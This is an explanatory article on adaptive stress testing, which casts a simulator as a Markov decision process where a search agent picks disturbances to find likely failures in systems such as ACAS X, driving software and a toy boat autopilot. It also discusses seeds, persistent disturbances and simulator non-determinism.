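# Simulators as Markov decision processes for stress testing: disturbances, failure events and time limits

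## Why failures are searched for in simulation

Before anyone depends on a safety-critical system, stress testing in simulation can reveal how it might fail. The system under test may be an aircraft's collision avoidance system, a car's driving software or a ship's autopilot. Testers connect it to a simulated environment that represents everything it interacts with, such as other traffic, weather, sensors and people. One run of the simulation, called an episode, advances in time steps. Every step includes random quantities called disturbances, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement. In ordinary simulation a random number generator draws the disturbances, but in stress testing a search program, called the agent, sets them to try to cause a failure. The episode ends when it reaches a state that the testers have defined in advance as a failure, or after a maximum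 number of time steps.

Adaptive stress testing is the best-developed form of this idea for our purposes. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel et al., 2018) treats the choice of disturbances as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence, and uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely path to a failure.

### Rare failures and long sequences

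By the time a system reaches this kind of testing, its developers have usually removed the common failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) counts this among the field's main difficulties, because testers tend to work on mature systems, late in development, where failures can be extremely rare. If a system fails in one episode out of a million when the simulator draws its disturbances at random, testers need a million episodes, on average, to see one failure, and a batch of a million has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Road and flight tests cannot replace simulation. They can be dangerous while the design is still changing, and, more fundamentally, failures are too rare for engineers to rely on physical testing, according to the Stanford thesis *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems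 in simulation*.

Failures are rare partly because they may need several unlucky events in a row. JuliaCon's *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), a conference talk, gives the example of two aircraft on a collision course, where a series of observation errors can mislead the controller meant to keep them apart. In an invented version of this case, each sensor reading has a 1 per cent chance of being badly wrong, independently of the others, and the controller can handle four bad readings in a row but not five. In episodes of 50 time steps, random simulation would produce five bad readings in a row about once in 220 million episodes. An agent that sets the sensor errors itself could do so in one episode, if it knew which sequence to try.

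The hard part is knowing which sequence to try, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of time steps. Even with only two possibilities per step, a good reading or a bad one, 50 steps allow 2⁵⁰ sequences, about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that ran a million episodes a second would take about 36 years to run them all, and ten more time steps would multiply that by 1,024. Most real disturbances allow far more than two possibilities per step. A gust, for example, can have any strength and any direction.

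Testers also cannot simplify the problem by studying the system on its own. Corso and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a test vehicle must not collide with pedestrians. Whether the vehicle meets this requirement depends on how it and the pedestrians react to each other over many steps.

Importance sampling makes random sampling less wasteful by drawing rare disturbances more often than they would really occur and correcting for this afterwards. Lee and colleagues accept that methods like this improve on plain random simulation, but object that they don't use the sequential structure of the problem.

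Formal verification instead builds a mathematical model of the system and proves that a safety property holds, or in some cases produces a counterexample. A completed proof covers every path in the model, whereas a search that finds no failures generally doesn't prove that there are none. But formal verification is hard to scale. Lee and colleagues observe that its applications often have to simplify the model or test subsets of the system, while a simulator can run the real software.

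### Any failure, the likeliest failure, or the chance of failure

People may search for failures in simulation with different goals, and Corso and colleagues separate three tasks, each with its own formula. In these formulas, **x** is the sequence of disturbances in one episode and f(**x**) is the resulting sequence of states. The disturbances alone determine the states because Corso and colleagues hold the system and the environment fixed. The symbol ψ stands for the safety property, for instance that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment, and f(**x**) ∉ ψ means that the episode violates it. The term p(**x**) measures how likely the sequence of disturbances is in normal operation. It comes from the disturbance model, a probability distribution that testers build from data or expert knowledge.

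A hypothetical driving system that fails on exactly three paths shows how the tasks differ. On path A, a pedestrian steps out just as the sensor misses a reading, with probability 1 in 10,000. On path B, the sensor misses three readings, with probability 1 in a million. On path C, an oncoming car swerves into the lane at the last moment, with probability 1 in 10 billion.

| Task | Formula | Answer in the example |
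| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsification | find any **x** with f(**x**) ∉ ψ | A, B or C, whichever the search reaches first |
| Most-likely failure analysis | maximise p(**x**) over all **x** with f(**x**) ∉ ψ | A |
| Failure probability estimation | P_fail = E[1{f(**x**) ∉ ψ}] | about 1 in 9,900 |

In the last formula, the expression in braces counts as 1 when the episode is a failure and 0 otherwise, so its average over the disturbance model is the probability of failure. In the example, this probability is the sum of the probabilities of A, B and C.

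Falsification is the least demanding of these tasks. The 2026 paper *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* describes the output of falsification as a witness, if one exists. A witness is an environment, together with the system's behaviour in it, that violates the specification.

In many domains a path to failure almost always exists, which is why Lee and colleagues care about likelihood. Path C restates their example. A car coming the other way can always swerve across at the last moment, and no driving system could then avoid the collision. An agent that freely controls the other car's steering will find this failure sooner or later. Engineers learn almost nothing about their software from it, though they might learn a good deal from Path A.

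Many falsification tools are also poorly suited to finding likely failures, because they search for the most severe failure, however improbable. They minimise a quantity called robustness, which is positive while a path respects the safety property, negative when the path violates it, and lower the worse the violation. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely failure.

Ranking failures by likelihood is only as reliable as the disturbance model. If the model badly understates how often pedestrians step into the road, path A can rank below path B, and the search will return the wrong one. The most likely single failure may also be a small part of the total risk. Ten thousand different paths with a probability of 1 in 10 million each add up to 1 in 1,000, ten times the probability of path A, but most-likely failure analysis would still return A. Only failure probability estimation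 accounts for that kind of risk, and it requires a lot of computation. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, a 2024 paper, describes exact computation as intractable for complex systems, so the probability has to be estimated from repeated simulation.

### Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning

A Markov decision process models someone making a series of decisions in a partly random world. Lee and colleagues define it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition probability function P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ.

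A small board game illustrates all five. A token moves from square 0 towards home, which is square 10 or beyond. On each turn the player either throws a die and moves one to six squares, or flips a coin and moves one or two. Square 7 is a pit, and a token that lands there is out of the game.

- The state is the square on which the token stands.
- The action is the choice between die and coin.
- The transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), say how likely each next state s′ is after action a in state s. From square 5 the coin puts the token in the pit with probability 1/2, the die with probability 1/6.
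- The reward, R(s, a), is the score for taking an action in a state. Here the player scores 1 on reaching home and 0 on every other move. (Since the outcome of a throw is random, R(s, a) is strictly the average score for that move.)
- The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward two turns away counts for 0.81 of its face value. With γ = 1 it counts in full.

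Lee and colleagues set γ to 1 because their episodes stop after a finite number of steps. The return is then the sum of the rewards in one episode.

The game has the Markov property because where the token goes next depends only on its present square and the present action. It doesn't matter whether the token reached square 5 in one throw or in five. A rule that allowed only three throws of the die per game would break the property, because the square alone would no longer determine what the player may do next. Including the number of remaining throws in the state would restore it.

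A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "flip the coin up to square 4, then throw the die". An optimal policy earns the highest expected return. On square 5, throwing the die and then playing as well as possible brings the token home with probability 29/36, or about 0.81. Flipping the coin gives 5/12, or about 0.42. These two numbers are values of the state-action value function, Q(s, a).

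The hand calculation needs the transition probabilities, and often nobody has them in usable form. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that work without them. The learning program plays many games, records what followed each action in each state, and shifts towards the actions that turned out well. A player who had never seen the die's faces could still learn this way that square 5 is a bad place for the coin.

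In a partially observable Markov decision process, the player cannot see the whole state. For example, the board might be behind a screen, with a helper who calls out after each turn only whether the token is in the first half or the second. The token still moves by the same rules, but the player has to choose based on everything the helper has called out so far. This case matters for stress testing because some or all of the state is hidden in many simulators.

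In stress testing, the agent's actions are disturbances and the system under test is part of its environment. The agent earns a high reward when it causes a failure by a likely path. It can build a sequence of disturbances one step at a time, whereas an ordinary optimiser searches over whole sequences. In a blog post introducing the field, the Stanford AI Lab names two drawbacks of searching over whole sequences: the space of sequences grows exponentially with their length, and the optimiser typically ignores the state of the environment when it picks a disturbance. If the Markov property holds, the agent can choose each disturbance using only the current state. What it has learned about two aircraft in a certain position, for example, then applies to every path that leads to that position.

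### From aircraft collision avoidance to a textbook

Adaptive stress testing began with an aircraft collision avoidance system, which has to be right in the last minute before two aircraft meet. The United States has required the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats since 1991, according to *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022). TCAS greatly reduced mid-air collisions, but engineers found its hand-written rules difficult to adapt to new kinds of aircraft and surveillance equipment. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), detects nearby aircraft and recommends manoeuvres to the pilots. ACAS X grew out of early work by Mykel Kochenderfer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, according to Stanford's *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments* (2025).

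Before ACAS X could replace a system with such a good record, someone had to look for encounters in which ACAS X would fail. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues presented a method for this in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* at the 2015 Digital Avionics Systems Conference in Prague. The method searches for the most likely sequence of states that leads to a chosen event, and it needs little from the simulator beyond some basic controls. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a reinforcement learning technique that grows a tree of possible choices and mostly explores the promising branches.

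Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues give the fuller account in an article released as a preprint in 2018 and published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020. As members of the ACAS X validation team, they received prototypes from the Federal Aviation Administration, searched for near mid-air collisions in encounters of two and three aircraft, and reported their findings to the developers. The article also covers simulators with hidden state. It adds a differential version of the method, which runs two simulators in parallel and looks for situations where the new system fails and the old one does not, a natural test for ACAS X as a replacement for TCAS.

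By then the method had moved to road vehicles. The survey by Corso and colleagues, published in the same journal in 2021, described adaptive stress testing as one of several approaches to the same tasks, alongside optimisation, path planning and importance sampling. Kochenderfer and three co-authors, two of whom also co-wrote the survey, have since written a textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* (2026). Booksellers list the MIT Press edition for 10 November 2026, although the JuliaCon talk directed its audience to a free PDF in July 2025. The book covers falsification and failure probability estimation, then formal methods, within a single framework.

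More recently, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applied almost the same formulation to ships. An adversarial agent selects the disturbances, and a simulator reports whether a failure has occurred.

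## How the tested system and its environment form one simulator

The agent interacts with a single program, the simulator, which advances one time step each time the agent supplies a disturbance. Within the simulator, the system under test and its environment react to each other.

### One time step

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give a driving example. A car starts 35 metres from a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second, so it would reach it in about three seconds if it never braked. A pedestrian is crossing and may move in any direction, and the car's sensors are imperfect. The system is the driving software, and the environment is everything else, including the pedestrian, the sensors and the car's own brakes and wheels.

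One time step runs like this:

1. The software receives an observation, here the sensors' estimate of where the pedestrian is.
2. It updates its memory and chooses an action, such as braking.
3. The agent sets the disturbance, which in this example covers both the pedestrian's movement and the sensor error.
4. The environment applies the action and the disturbance together. The car slows, the pedestrian moves, and the sensors produce the observation for the next step.

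Lee and colleagues write this cycle as two equations, the first for the system and the second for the environment:

(μₜ₊₁, aₜ) = ℳ(μₜ, oₜ)

(zₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = ℰ(zₜ, aₜ, xₜ)

The system ℳ takes its internal state μ and the observation o, and produces its next internal state and an action a. The environment ℰ takes its own state z, the system's action a and the disturbance x, and produces its next state and the next observation. In the Markov decision process, the agent's action is the disturbance x, not a.

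Lee and colleagues start from a more general form, in which the system's output depends on all past and current observations, and the environment's output depends on all past and current actions and disturbances. The shorter form is valid if μ and z together hold everything from the past that affects what happens next. The state of the whole simulator is then the two states stacked, s = [μ, z], so if μ has 20 numbers and z has 10, s has 30.

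If the agent can corrupt a sensor reading, z must include the latest reading, because the true positions alone no longer determine what the software will do next. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent across time steps, with a density p(x | s) that may depend on the state, but a real gust of wind can last for several steps. To represent such gusts, a modeller can store the current wind in z and let the disturbance be the change in wind.

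### The system inside the transition function

When the agent chooses x in state s, ℳ computes the system's action a, ℰ uses it, and the simulator moves to the next state s′, all within one step. The agent doesn't choose a and doesn't need to see it. For the agent, the step is a single transition from s to s′ under x, which includes both the software's braking rule and the physics of the tyres.

Changing the braking software therefore changes the transition function, and so the Markov decision process, even if the environment stays the same. Disturbances that made the old version fail may not make the new one fail, because it brakes at different times.

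Once the agent chooses a value for x, both equations are deterministic and only one next state is possible, whereas in the board game the next state depends on the throw of a die.

In some tests the system doesn't influence the environment. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested a trajectory predictor, the part of an aircraft's flight management system that computes a detailed flight path from a flight plan. The plan lists waypoints, the positions that the aircraft should pass. The predictor needs a complete plan before it can run, so each "time step" is one waypoint with its wind, and the simulator ran the predictor only after the agent had added 12 waypoints. Each run took a lot of computation, and this method needed only 5,000 runs for 5,000 episodes, compared with 60,000 if the simulator had run the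 predictor after every waypoint.

### Three calls

To run a search, the agent needs three functions from the simulator:

- **Initialize** puts the simulator in its initial state, which stays the same throughout one search. To cover different starting situations, testers run several searches. Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters in this way.
- **Step** applies a disturbance and advances the simulator by one time step. It returns the likelihood of the disturbance, ρ = p(x | s), a true-or-false failure indicator e, and the miss distance d, a number that says how close the simulation came to a failure.
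- **IsTerminal** returns true if the simulator has reached a failure event or the maximum number of time steps, t_max.

The agent doesn't need to be able to set the simulator to an arbitrary state. If the disturbance is continuous, ρ is a probability density, so it can be greater than 1. It is useful for comparing disturbances, but it isn't the probability that a particular disturbance occurs.

Koren and colleagues use the same three calls, but their Step returns only the likelihood and the failure indicator. They treat closeness to failure as an optional part of the reward. In the crosswalk example, they measure this closeness as the distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the episode.

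The two versions also check for failure at different moments. In Lee and colleagues' version, Step evaluates the failure indicator in the current state and then makes the move. In Koren and colleagues' version, Step makes the move and then reports on the new state. For an episode that enters a failure in state s₃, the difference looks like this:

| Call to Step | Move | Indicator if checked before the move | Indicator if checked after the move |
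| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | s₀ to s₁ | no failure (s₀) | no failure (s₁) |
| 2 | s₁ to s₂ | no failure (s₁) | no failure (s₂) |
| 3 | s₂ to s₃ | no failure (s₂) | failure (s₃) |
| 4 | beyond s₃ | failure (s₃) | no fourth call |

If the simulator checks for a terminal state before the move, an episode takes one extra call to Step. The search algorithm of Lee and colleagues handles this by calling IsTerminal before each Step. IsTerminal has already identified s₃ as terminal before the fourth call to Step, so the algorithm uses that call only to collect the final reward and leaves the fourth disturbance out of the recorded path. With t_max = 50, an episode without a failure takes 51 calls if the check comes before the move and 50 if it comes after, although 50 moves count in both cases.

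Mixing the conventions causes errors. For example, a programmer might put the Step function that checks before the move in a loop that calls IsTerminal after each Step. The loop would stop after the third call, when the indicator still refers to s₂, and the program would record a failure as a timeout.

Checking for the end of the run after the move can also cause an error in the reward. The agent normally earns the logarithm of ρ on an ordinary step and a separate reward at the end. Here the third call both applies the third disturbance and ends the run, so it has to return both rewards. If it returns only the final reward, the total leaves out the likelihood of the last disturbance, and the agent can make that disturbance as improbable as it likes without penalty.

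### Open environment, closed system

Testers of a black-box program can only supply inputs and read outputs, while testers of a white-box program can also read its code and internal state. Gray-box access is somewhere in between.

Lee et al. and Koren et al. both describe the whole simulator as a black box. But Step has to return the likelihood of each disturbance, so some part of the simulator must have access to the disturbance model. Moss et al. therefore treat the system and the environment separately. They keep the system strictly black-box, since its output is enough to compute the failure indicator and the miss distance, but the environment may have to be white-box because the reward depends on its probabilities.

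This division suits the way testing often works. The testers usually write the environment, including its probabilities, while the system may come from a manufacturer who won't share the source code.

AdaStress, a software package for adaptive stress testing, uses the terms "black-box" and "gray-box" slightly differently, to describe how the agent controls the disturbances. In black-box mode, the simulation does not expose its random variables, and the package only sets a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. In gray-box mode, the package draws the random variables itself and passes their values to the simulation. The system's code can remain closed in both modes.

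Simulators also differ in when the agent can intervene. The documentation of the AST Toolbox, a Python package, distinguishes closed-loop simulations, which accept a disturbance at every step, from open-loop simulations, which need the full list before they start, for example in a specification file. It describes the open-loop type as likely to be far more common. An open-loop simulation can still fit the formulation if the surrounding program collects the agent's choices one by one and runs the simulation at the end, much as Moss and colleagues did with their waypoints.

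### The ACAS X encounter simulator

To test ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, Lee and colleagues built a simulator with one loop for each aircraft. Every aircraft in an encounter carries an identical copy of ACAS X.

The sensor model gives each copy its own aircraft's altitude, vertical rate and heading, along with the distance, direction and relative altitude of the other aircraft. The readings contain no noise, so the agent cannot cause a failure by corrupting them.

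ACAS X uses these readings to decide whether to issue an advisory, an instruction to the pilot such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The copies on the two aircraft exchange messages so that they don't send both aircraft in the same vertical direction. The ACAS X prototype was a binary library, a compiled program without source code. Other software could initialise it and step it forward, but could not read its internal state. The older system, TCAS, was a library with the same inputs and outputs, so Lee and colleagues could swap one for the other without changing the environment.

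The pilot model covers what pilots intend to do and how they respond to advisories. Their intentions come from a statistical model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory derived from radar records of the national airspace. Pilots comply perfectly with advisories, after a delay of exactly five seconds for the first and three seconds for any later one. Once per simulated second, the aircraft model computes each aircraft's new speed, position and orientation as if the current rates of change held for the whole second.

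In these experiments, the disturbances are the pilots' own commands for acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate. Everything else is deterministic. Once a pilot begins to comply with an advisory, the advisory determines the vertical rate, and the agent controls only acceleration and turn rate.

Because pilots respond with a delay, the state has to include more than the positions and speeds of the aircraft. A pilot who received "climb" three seconds ago will start to climb in two seconds, but the aircraft's motion does not show this yet. The environment state z must therefore include pending advisories and the time left before the pilot acts on each. The system's internal state μ depends on earlier readings, because ACAS X cannot measure the other aircraft's vertical rate directly and estimates it from a series of altitudes. The library hides μ, so the agent cannot observe all of s. For this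 reason, Lee and colleagues let the agent choose seeds instead of disturbances.

### Two software packages

AdaStress and POMDPStressTesting.jl both implement this interface in the programming language Julia. Testers write a few short functions around their own simulation, and the package supplies the search methods.

| Purpose | AdaStress | POMDPStressTesting.jl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return to the initial state | `reset!` | `BlackBox.initialize!` |
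| Advance one time step | `step!` | `BlackBox.evaluate!` |
| Give the log-likelihood | `step!` | `GrayBox.transition!` |
| Report a failure | `isevent` | `BlackBox.isevent` |
| Give the miss distance | `distance` | `BlackBox.distance` |
| Report the end of the episode | `isterminal` | `BlackBox.isterminal` |

NASA's *fmdtools-AdaStress integration* connects AdaStress to a Python model of a water pump. NASA warns that this notebook may not run correctly, but the code is a short example of the black-box mode. The `step!` function draws a number between zero and one billion, passes it to the pump model as a seed, and returns the logarithm of the resulting probability density. A failure is a fault in the part of the pump that moves the water. The miss distance is the number of entries in the pressure record at or below 15, so it shrinks as pressures above 15 become more frequent.

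The second package's function names distinguish the environment from the system. Moss (2021) argues in *POMDPStressTesting.jl* that this separation allows wider validation of complex black-box systems. He recommends using seeds as the agent's actions when the environment is complicated or its probability distributions are inaccessible, and direct sampling when testers want finer control over the search.

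The tutorial for the POMDPStressTesting package uses the example of a point on a line. The point starts at 0, moves at each step by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and fails if it gets 10 or more away from 0 within 30 steps. The `evaluate!` function moves the point and then checks for failure, the same order as in Koren and colleagues' version.

The package apparently counts the last disturbance, although its reference page, SISL's *Library/Interface*, lists the log-likelihood only for steps that don't end the episode. In the path recorded in the tutorial, the tenth and last move is 1.31 and takes the point from 9.18 to 10.49. The value stored for that step is −1.78, which is the logarithm of the normal density at 1.31.

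### A toy system for the following sections

Nothing in the tutorial corrects the point's position, so there is hardly a system to test. A slightly different example has one. Let y be a boat's distance from its course, positive on one side and negative on the other. An autopilot observes y and steers back half of the way, so its action is a = −0.5y. The environment then adds a disturbance x, such as the push of a wave:

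yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + aₜ + xₜ = 0.5yₜ + xₜ

The boat starts at y₀ = 0. In normal operation, x is drawn independently at each step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A failure is any position with |y| ≥ 3. The factor 0.5 in the transition function comes from the autopilot. An autopilot that corrected only a fifth of the distance would give 0.8y + x.

The autopilot has no memory and the environment's only state is the boat's position y, so the simulator's state s is y. Step returns three values. The likelihood is ρ = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), which is about 0.40 for x = 0, 0.24 for x = 1 and 0.05 for x = 2. The failure indicator is true when |y| ≥ 3. The miss distance is 3 − |y|, or 0 once the boat has failed.

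With disturbances of 1, 2 and 2, the boat moves from 0 to 1, then to 2.5, then to 3.25, and the episode ends in a failure after three moves. Two disturbances of 2 from the start also cause a failure, since they take the boat to 2 and then to exactly 3. But a disturbance of 1.5 at every step never causes a failure, because the autopilot always cancels enough of the disturbance to keep the boat below 3.

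In random simulation, the first move has a 0.27 per cent chance of causing a failure. If the boat kept sailing after each failure, it would spend about 0.9 per cent of its time steps outside the limits in the long run.

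## Disturbances as actions and simulator states as observations

When the agent chooses the disturbances instead of leaving them random, nothing else about the simulator changes. In the boat example, the autopilot still steers by the same rule.

### From chance to choice

Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2026), in *Policy Optimization in Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Action Spaces via Mixed Gradients*, describe two equivalent ways to write a Markov decision process. One gives the probability of each next state, as in the board game. The other, the "disturbance" form, is a fixed rule that takes noise as one of its inputs:

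sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ)

Here a is the decision maker's action and ξ is the noise. For the die in the board game, the first form gives each of the next six squares a probability of 1/6. In the second, the token moves ξ squares, where ξ is a random whole number from 1 to 6. Both forms describe the same game, but the second puts all the chance into ξ, so anyone who could set ξ would decide where the token lands.

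In stress testing, the transition already includes the system's rule for choosing a, so the only remaining inputs are the state and the noise, and the agent controls the noise. In the first form of the boat example, the next position is normally distributed with mean 0.5y and variance 1. In the second, it is 0.5y + x, where x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent chooses x instead of having it drawn at random.

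This is legitimate because the agent, if it chooses only disturbances that the disturbance model allows, can only produce paths that the simulator could have produced by chance. If it drew every x from the disturbance model, it would be running ordinary simulation. Choosing x changes how often each path comes up, but a path's likelihood in normal operation is still the product of the values p(x | s) along it. The disturbance model now only scores the agent's choices, and the reward uses that score.

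The system must not have access to the agent's knowledge of upcoming disturbances. In Alvo and colleagues' setting, the simulator has access to the whole noise sequence during training, but the decision maker doesn't see it when acting. Similarly, the autopilot has to steer without being told how hard the next wave will push, although the agent knows.

When the agent finds a failure, it gives the engineers a list of disturbances that they can replay from the same starting state, no matter how complex its policy is.

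The same simulator has many disturbance forms, and when disturbances are continuous, "the most likely failure" depends on which quantities the tester chooses to score. For example, software often produces a normally distributed x by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and then converting it. If the tester declared u to be the disturbance, the boat would behave exactly as before, but a calm sea and a freak wave would get the same score because u has the same density everywhere. Physical quantities, such as the force of a wave, are easier to defend as disturbances than numbers inside a random number generator.

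### Disturbances that persist

Lee and colleagues assume that, given the state, each disturbance is independent of the earlier ones. Multiplying the likelihoods of the separate steps is correct only under this assumption, and gusts that last for several steps break it.

A robot experiment includes a gust model that shows the size of the error. Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *Knocked Off Course*, tested three AI models that steer a simulated robot as it follows a person, using a camera and a written description. Their gusts fade over about four time steps. Scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the gust g in one direction follows the rule

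gₜ = 0.78gₜ₋₁ + 0.63ξₜ

where ξ is independent normal noise with variance 1. Under this rule, three gusts of strength 2 in a row are about 8 per cent as likely as three steps of calm. A disturbance model that treats the gusts as independent puts the figure at 0.25 per cent, which is 33 times too low. It also gives exactly the same figure to a gust that reverses direction at every step (2, then −2, then 2). Under the rule above, that sequence is hundreds of trillions of times less likely than calm.

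An agent with the wrong model will therefore avoid plausible steady pushes, which can cause more failures. Zlotnikov and colleagues compared gusts with a constant current of the same average strength per step. At the highest strength, the current reduced the three models' successes by 66, 47 and 59 per cent relative to runs without disturbances. The gusts reduced them by 36, 19 and 33 per cent. Gusts partly cancel out over time, while a current keeps pushing in the same direction.

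For gusts, storing the wind in the environment's state and having the agent set ξ instead of g fixes the formulation. For a constant current, the agent would choose the direction once, at the start, and the state would store it for the rest of the episode. Both fixes require knowing how long real disturbances last, which can't be learned from data on single time steps.

The simulator's physics can carry the effect of a disturbance from one time step to the next. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), the agent sets a pedestrian's acceleration at a crosswalk. The accelerations are independent with a mean of zero, but the state includes the pedestrian's speed, so the pedestrian keeps walking the same way unless the agent intervenes. The sensor errors in the same test don't carry over between steps. If glare made a real sensor read half a metre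 too far left for a whole second, this disturbance model would treat that as a series of unrelated errors that happen to match.

### Setting the value or setting the seed

An agent can set the disturbance directly. In a small example from Koren and colleagues, the system under test is a neural network that pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. The agent's action at every step is a single number, the force it adds. The system fails if the pole tilts too far or the cart moves too far from its starting point.

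In the crosswalk test, the agent sets six numbers per pedestrian at each step, or 12 with two pedestrians. Two of the six are the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road. The other four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed in those same directions.

The agent can instead set only a seed, which Lee and colleagues represent as a vector of integers. The simulator then draws the disturbance from its own disturbance model, and the agent learns how likely the disturbance was but not what it was. If the agent picks seeds uniformly at random, the disturbances follow the disturbance model.

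Setting random seeds instead of disturbances makes it much easier to connect a large simulator. Such programs often have many components, each with its own hidden state and random draws. A tester who sets disturbances directly would have to find every draw and replace it with an input. Seeds require control over the random number generator, which Lee and colleagues describe as generally easy to get.

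The drawback is that seeds have no meaningful order. If a push of 1.9 almost tips the pole, a push of 2 is a sensible next try. But if seed 7 produced the push of 1.9, seed 8 might produce a push of −0.4. The agent therefore cannot generalise from one seed to its neighbours. It can only remember which seeds worked and draw new ones. On the boat, a random seed gives a disturbance above 2 about once in 44 tries.

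A single seed also sets all the disturbances in a step at once. In the crosswalk test, the most likely collisions come mostly from the pedestrian's movement, with almost no sensor error. An agent that sets values directly can choose a movement and leave the errors at zero, while an agent that sets seeds has to find a seed that produces both the right movement and four tiny errors. The chance that four independent, normally distributed errors all fall within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero is about 1 in 25,000, and the agent would need such a seed at every step.

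Koren, Alsaif and colleagues ran both kinds of agent on three versions of the crosswalk. In the table, a score of 0 would mean that every disturbance took its average value, and lower scores mean less likely collisions. For the middle column, they recalculated the score of the seed agent's path as if the sensor errors had been zero.

| Starting position | Seeds | Seeds, errors counted as zero | Direct values |
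| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the lane | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the middle of the lane | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Unwanted sensor error explains 60 points of the 69-point gap between the two agents in the first row, but only about half of the gap in the third. With two pedestrians, a single seed also determines both of their movements together. The pedestrian who isn't hit ought to do nothing unusual, but in the seed agent's path they suddenly accelerate across the road. In the path found by the agent with direct control, the same pedestrian turns slightly and then walks on.

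The comparison between seeds and values is confounded because the seed agent used tree search and did not observe the simulator's state, while the other agent was a neural network that observed the pedestrians' positions. The column without sensor errors comes closest to isolating the disadvantage of using seeds. Since a seed can be a vector, testers could also try giving each pedestrian and each sensor its own seed. The agent could then vary each pedestrian's disturbances separately, but it would still get small errors only by chance.

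### When the simulator doesn't repeat itself

A list of seeds or disturbances is a useful record of a failure only if the same list always leads to the same path. This requires the agent to control all the randomness in the simulation, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) state in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*. Many driving simulators don't meet this condition, even when testers fix every seed.

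Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how much repeated runs differ in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. They repeated scenarios with cars and pedestrians, using the same actions in every run, and found that positions deviated from their average by up to 59 cm. They considered 1 cm acceptable for testing in a city. CARLA stayed within that limit only when the computer ran at 75 per cent of its capacity or less and the simulation stopped as soon as a vehicle collided with something.

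To keep the picture smooth on any computer, a game engine may use the time the last frame took as the length of the next physics step. On a busy machine, the steps get longer and the cars end up in slightly different places. Engines also split work between processor cores, and the order in which the pieces finish can vary. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding errors, which are often blamed too, are the same every time a program runs on the same hardware and does its calculations in the same order, though parallel work can change that order.

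Software testers call a test flaky if repeated runs of it give different results. Estimates of how common this is in driving simulation vary widely:

- Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).
- Amini and colleagues found "soft" flakiness, where the measured outcome shifts between runs, in 4 to 68 per cent of tests, depending on the set-up. "Hard" flakiness, where a pass turns into a fail or the reverse, reached 74 per cent in some set-ups. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, report these figures.
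- *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) puts the share at 1 to 5 per cent, depending on what counts as a failed test.

These studies used different simulators, tests and definitions, so their results can't be meaningfully averaged. They do show that a tester can't assume exact replay and has to measure it on the actual simulator and computer. Comparing average results isn't enough. When Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated a set of undisturbed robot episodes, the success rate changed by less than one percentage point, but individual episodes can come out differently even when the success rate is steady.

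Adaptive stress testing is especially sensitive to small deviations, because the most likely failures tend to barely meet the failure condition. The most likely way for the boat to fail in exactly two steps is a disturbance of 1.2 followed by one of 2.4, which takes it to exactly 3. A stronger push would also cause a failure, but the search doesn't favor it because it is less likely. If the replay puts the boat at 2.99 instead, the failure doesn't occur.

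The randomness can also come from the system under test. Valle and colleagues studied software from the lift manufacturer Orona that decides which lift answers each call. The simulator around it is deterministic, but the software uses a genetic algorithm that tries random variations of its plans, so the same passengers can get different lifts on different runs. Testers who can set the algorithm's seed can replay a run exactly, but if they keep the seed fixed, their search covers only one of the ways the software might behave.

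Other remedies leave the variation between runs in place. To cut failing tests down to the parts that matter, Valle and colleagues ran each shortened test repeatedly and compared the failures statistically. This takes many more simulations, but they found that the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they left out stretches in which the runs could diverge. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running each test in two simulators and giving more trust to results on which they agree. That helps filter failures after a search, but during the search the agent still can't return reliably to a state it has visited.

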